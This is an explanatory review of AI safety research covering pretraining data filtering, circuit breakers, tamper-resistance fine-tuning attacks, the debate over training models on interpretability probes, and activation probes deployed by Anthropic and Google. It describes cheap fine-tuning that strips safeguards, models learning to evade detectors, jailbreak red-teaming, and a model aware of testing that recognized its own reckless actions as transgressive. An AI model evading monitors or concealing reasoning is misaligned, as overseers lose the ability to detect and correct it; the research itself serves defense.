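Removing safety training by fine-tuning takes little compute, partly because the model already has the abilities that safety training blocks. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested what happens if a model never acquires those abilities. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out documents related to dangerous biology. A keyword list flagged suspect documents, and in one version a classifier reviewed some of them. The stricter filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Models trained on filtered data did much worse on WMDP-Bio questions than a model trained on unfiltered data, but about as well on unrelated tests.

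For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues trained circuit breakers into the unfiltered model, with losses at six layers from 5 to 30, and made another version that added LAT. Before any tampering, these defenses and filtering gave similar protection. Further training separated them:

| Test | Filtering | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on dangerous biology | Resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens | Failed far sooner |
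| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text | No change | Protection faded quickly |
| Answer supplied in the prompt | Model used it | Model mostly failed to use it |

The Wikipedia result is the most informative about circuit breakers. General encyclopedia text is unlikely to teach a model specialized facts about pathogens, so the knowledge must have survived in the weights. The losses at six layers had blocked access to it, and unrelated training removed the block. Filtered models had little of this knowledge to recover, so they would have had to learn it from scratch.

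Filtering works better against dangers that depend on specialized knowledge than against threats or scams, which a model can write with ordinary language skills. A 10,000-step attack can also be inexpensive. A forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the cost of such a run at about $200. It also notes a lack of rigorous studies of how resistance changes with model size.

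Combining filtering with circuit breakers gave the best protection overall. Circuit breakers made the filtered models more resistant to prompts containing worked examples and to attacks on their hidden states. They also made up for filtering's main weakness by preventing the models from using dangerous information in the prompt. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal states without training it. But all the defenses, including the combination, failed when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and also supplied the relevant passage in the prompt.

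## Does training on a model's internal signals spoil them for monitoring?

Training on a model's internal signals can spoil them for monitoring, depending on what the training rewards. A loss that lowers a model's score on a harm probe can make the probe less trustworthy without making the model safer. A loss that trains the model to represent harm more clearly strengthens the signal, although it can also make a probe look more reliable than it is. Developers can also read the layers without training on them, as Anthropic and Google both reported doing with probes in 2026.

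### The rule and the case for exceptions

Using a probe to train a model may make the probe less reliable for monitoring that model. Models trained against a detector can learn to avoid triggering it without changing their behavior, as OpenAI found in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) when it penalized "bad thoughts" in written reasoning.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), turned this concern into a rule. When a model produces an output X and people use an interpretability technique T to examine how the model produced it, developers should train only on X, because T "is how you figure out when the model is misbehaving". Mowshowitz adds that the rule is hard to follow completely, because a monitor's findings still influence the model if developers use them to decide which training tasks to repair.

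Taken literally, the rule forbids intermediate supervision, because a harm classifier attached to layer 10 is both an extra output head and a probe whose reading feeds into the loss. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) describes these as two ways of thinking about the same thing.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, revived the debate in 2026 by using probes as rewards. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a forum thread, asked whether the company's plan to split gradients into meaningful components and apply only some of them avoids the problem. Some safety researchers argued that such training deserves study because internal signals might show whether a model behaved well for the right reason or only because it was being tested, which outputs alone can't show. They argued that all training optimizes an imperfect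 stand-in for good behavior, so the effect of using internal signals is an empirical question. They also doubted that interpretability was reliable enough yet to serve as a final safety test.

Critics reply that a developer who trains on outputs can still check the written reasoning and then the hidden states, but after training on the hidden states there may be no deeper signal left to check. They also worry that companies will adopt a useful method unless someone has already shown that it causes harm. Defenders answer that "internals" covers many different signals, and that spoiling one probe does not necessarily spoil the others. They would allow exceptions when other measures are kept out of training.

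Following the rule doesn't guarantee a trustworthy monitor either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training only on outputs can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. Hidden-state probes can change too, as Zhu and colleagues' probe for refusal did after fine-tuning on harmless reasoning problems. Developers therefore need to recheck their probes after any substantial training.

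### Penalizing a signal or making it clearer

The debate often treats all training on internals alike, but two losses on the same probe can have opposite effects. Let $z$ be a linear probe's score for a hidden state and $q = \sigma(z)$ the resulting probability of harm. A penalty and a classification loss are

$$L_{\text{penalize}} = q, \qquad L_{\text{clarify}} = -y\log q - (1-y)\log(1-q)$$

where $y$ is 1 for harmful text and 0 for harmless text, according to a label that doesn't come from the probe. Their derivatives with respect to $z$ are $q(1-q)$ and $q - y$. Suppose that the probe reads $q = 0.8$. On harmful text, the derivatives are $0.16$ and $-0.2$, so training lowers the score under the first loss and raises it under the second. On harmless text they are $0.16$ and $0.8$, and both losses lower the score. The two losses therefore conflict only on harmful text, which is where a monitor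 has to work.

A penalty can still improve behavior if the model writes its own responses during training, because the model can lower the score by writing something harmless. If it is trained on a fixed harmful text instead, it can lower the score only by changing its hidden states.

Making the signal clearer also carries a risk, because the model may learn a shortcut that lowers the loss instead of learning to recognize harm better. Training optimizes the probe's accuracy, so high accuracy on similar examples is no longer independent evidence that the model recognizes harm better.

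Some evidence suggests that making a signal clearer can also change the model's behavior. A commenter on Byrnes's essay points to an experiment in which researchers trained a small adapter in a language model together with a probe for hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). The model became more cautious about what it claimed, although the training included no separate loss for caution.

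Current safety methods don't all fall neatly into one group:

| Method | What the loss rewards | Closest to |
|---|---|---|
| Harm classifier at a middle layer | Harmful and harmless text become easier to separate | Clarifying |
| SafeInt | Jailbreaks look more like plain harmful requests | Clarifying |
| Circuit breakers | Harmful text leaves its original directions | Penalizing |
| RepNoise | Harmful answers look like noise | Penalizing |
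| DeepAlign | States after a harmful opening look harmless | Penalizing |
| Safety-direction penalty | The signal stays at its original strength | Neither |
| LAT, ReFAT and DeepRefusal | The model refuses despite disturbed states | Neither |

Circuit breakers are a borderline case because their loss makes probes fitted to the original model unreliable but doesn't require harmful text to resemble harmless text. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that new probes could still detect ordinary harmful text after circuit-breaker training. New probes also worked on such text after training with the version of RepNoise that best resisted attacks. Neither result shows that new probes would work on an unfamiliar attack.

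### Whether the gradient passes through the probe

Defenders of exceptions distinguish two ways to train on a probe. If the probe's score is part of the loss, backpropagation computes

$$\frac{\partial q}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial q}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial \theta}$$

and changes the weights $\theta$ so that the same text produces a different hidden state $h$. In reinforcement learning, the score can instead be part of a reward $R$ for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The update then follows

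$$\mathbb{E}\left[R\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the response. $R$ is only a number here, and no gradient passes through the probe. Training makes well-scored responses more likely but doesn't directly reward the model for representing the same response differently.

This removes the most direct pressure on the signal, but not all of it. The hidden states can still drift because every update changes the weights that produce them, and training still rewards any response that the probe wrongly classifies as acceptable. The methods in this field mostly don't benefit, because circuit breakers, RepNoise and harm classifiers at middle layers all send gradients directly into the hidden states.

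Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, went further in protecting the signal. They used probes that detect hallucinations to reward a model for correcting or withdrawing doubtful claims. The probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text, so changes in the trained model's own states could not affect the reward. When the probes also ran during use, the trained model was 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original. Goodfire, the company behind the work, also reports that the probe still worked as a monitor after training. This is the best positive example so far, but Goodfire has a commercial interest in the method, and the study concerns factual claims rather than harmful requests.

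Byrnes's defense depends on a stronger separation between what the reward trains and what it measures. He agrees with Mowshowitz that straightforwardly training language models on interpretability signals is almost certainly a bad idea, unless the interpretability tools become robust to attack. But he believes that human brains do something similar safely enough to be worth studying. People feel compassion when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so the reward must depend on their beliefs. In his account, that reward updates desires, while a separate process updates beliefs by checking predictions, so the reward doesn't directly alter the beliefs it depends on.

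Byrnes qualified this in February 2026, saying that rewards can make a deceptive plan more common if it already exists and the probe misses it, even though they don't create the plan. He doesn't consider the approach a complete solution, and he notes that human social instincts fail in similar indirect ways.

A language model has no such division, since the same weights support both what it represents and what it does. Commenters suggested updating only the parameters responsible for "desires", but it isn't clear that such parameters exist. A cruder separation is to train only the layers above the one a probe reads. Lower layers don't depend on higher ones, so the probe's reading of any given text stays exactly the same. DeepAlign changes only layers 21 to 30 of Llama-3, so it leaves a probe at layer 20 intact, while circuit breakers change every layer up to 20. Freezing the lower layers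 preserves only what they already represent, including any reliance on wording.

### Easier solutions and held-out probes

Another argument for exceptions is that training tends to find the easiest solution. A probe used in training can therefore work even if it can be fooled, as long as behaving well is easier. This may explain why hallucinations were a favorable case, since a model can often avoid them by giving the facts it has learned and marking the rest as uncertain. Mowshowitz accepts that good behavior can be easier at first, but expects that enough further training will find a way to fool the probe.

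Safety training has one advantage here, since chat models can already refuse requests. But a model can also easily refuse everything that looks alarming, so a low score on a harm probe may come with over-refusal. The argument is weakest where the task rewards the bad behavior, for instance when cheating on a coding test is easier than solving it.

The most practical safeguard is to keep some measures out of training and use them only for checking. These measures need to make different errors from the ones used in training, and reading a different layer doesn't guarantee that. Wang, Wei and colleagues' probes at the first, middle and last layers all relied on surface patterns in the prompts. A held-out probe fitted to the same data as the probe used in training could miss the same failures.

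A separate classifier that uses the text as input may be a better check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compared how a probe and two such classifiers ranked jailbreak attempts. The two classifiers' rankings agreed with each other more than the probe's agreed with the stronger classifier's. All three were trained on the same kind of data, so the difference probably arose because the probe used the model's internal signals instead of the text.

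Refitting the probe after training is reasonable, but refitting it repeatedly during training is more controversial. Some researchers fear that each round makes the model harder to probe in general. Others propose adding the refitted probe's accuracy to the loss, so that training keeps the signal readable. That would turn the penalty into a clarifying loss, which would still need independent tests.

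### Reading the layers without training them

A developer who only wants to block harmful requests can avoid these problems by leaving the model unchanged. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, considered training Anthropic's main model to detect harm or making it more robust with a method such as circuit breakers. They chose not to because this could damage the model's performance, complicate its training and make the defense harder to update.

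They instead fitted linear probes to the intermediate activations of a Claude 3 Sonnet model. The training data was about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons and half harmless, with many rewritten as jailbreaks, ciphers or other languages. One probe averaged the hidden states over the whole prompt. Another read a single token after an added question about whether the prompt was harmful, which encouraged the model to gather the relevant information there without any training. The third scored every token and kept a moving average,

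$$E_t = 0.5\,s_t + 0.5\,E_{t-1}$$

where $s_t$ is the score at token $t$. Its final score was the highest value of $E_t$. Suppose that five neighboring tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 0.9 and the rest score 0.05. The plain average is 0.054, but the moving average reaches about 0.87.

The researchers also retrained a separate copy of the model's last layer as a classifier. They compared these methods with smaller language models trained for the same task. The costs are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the real ones confidential:

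| Detector | Added computation | Performance similar to |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the prompt | 0.1% | Worse than a model costing 0.6% |
| Moving average | 0.1% | Between models costing 2% and 9% |
| Added question | 3% | Between models costing 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | A model costing 25% |

In one setup, the moving-average probe or the retrained layer served as a first filter, and a large classifier checked only what it passed on. This cut computation more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. The harmful test set had about 4,000 rewritten questions and 2,500 successful attacks by human testers. Those testers had attacked other models without knowing about the probes, so the study didn't test adaptive attacks. Cunningham and colleagues warn that an attacker who fools the first filter never faces the stronger classifier.

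### Probes in use in 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* developed this design further. Its probe reads all layers of an unchanged Claude model at once and scores the response as the model writes it. The training labels cover whole conversations, which creates a problem, because a harmful conversation can begin harmlessly. The loss therefore gives each token a weight

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}$$

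where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's score averaged over 16 tokens. Tokens that look harmless get little weight, so the probe isn't punished for a low score before the harm appears. On about 7,000 stored attack conversations, the version that read every layer let through about 1.4% of attacks, and versions that read fewer layers did worse. Several depths can thus be useful to a monitor even if supervising them all doesn't improve the model. The probe did, however, flag harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

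In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier, and the combined system would have refused 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% to computation. Human testers made about 198,000 attempts against this system and found one high-risk vulnerability. At the earlier system's rate of 13 in 695,000, we would expect three or four. If the attempts were independent, testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time at that rate, so the improvement is plausible but not certain.

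Anthropic argues that a model's internal states are much harder to manipulate than its output, but the test covered the probe and the classifier together, so it can't confirm this. Google DeepMind's results are less encouraging. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes fitted to a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the researchers replaced averaging with designs that pick out the highest-scoring tokens or passages. When a language model handled the 8% of cases where the probe was uncertain, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone, though the error bars were wide. The work informed probes that Google has deployed in Gemini, but the researchers report that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success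 of adaptive attacks.

Anthropic also used a probe when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, the cybersecurity safeguard first screens the model's internal activations, and a classifier then judges any traffic flagged by that screen. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model also describes using internal activations to check for things the model doesn't put into words, such as awareness that it is being tested. This analysis indicated that the model sometimes recognized its reckless actions as transgressive while carrying them out. Mowshowitz's rule is mainly meant to protect these audits, because training on a related internal signal could make their results harder to trust.
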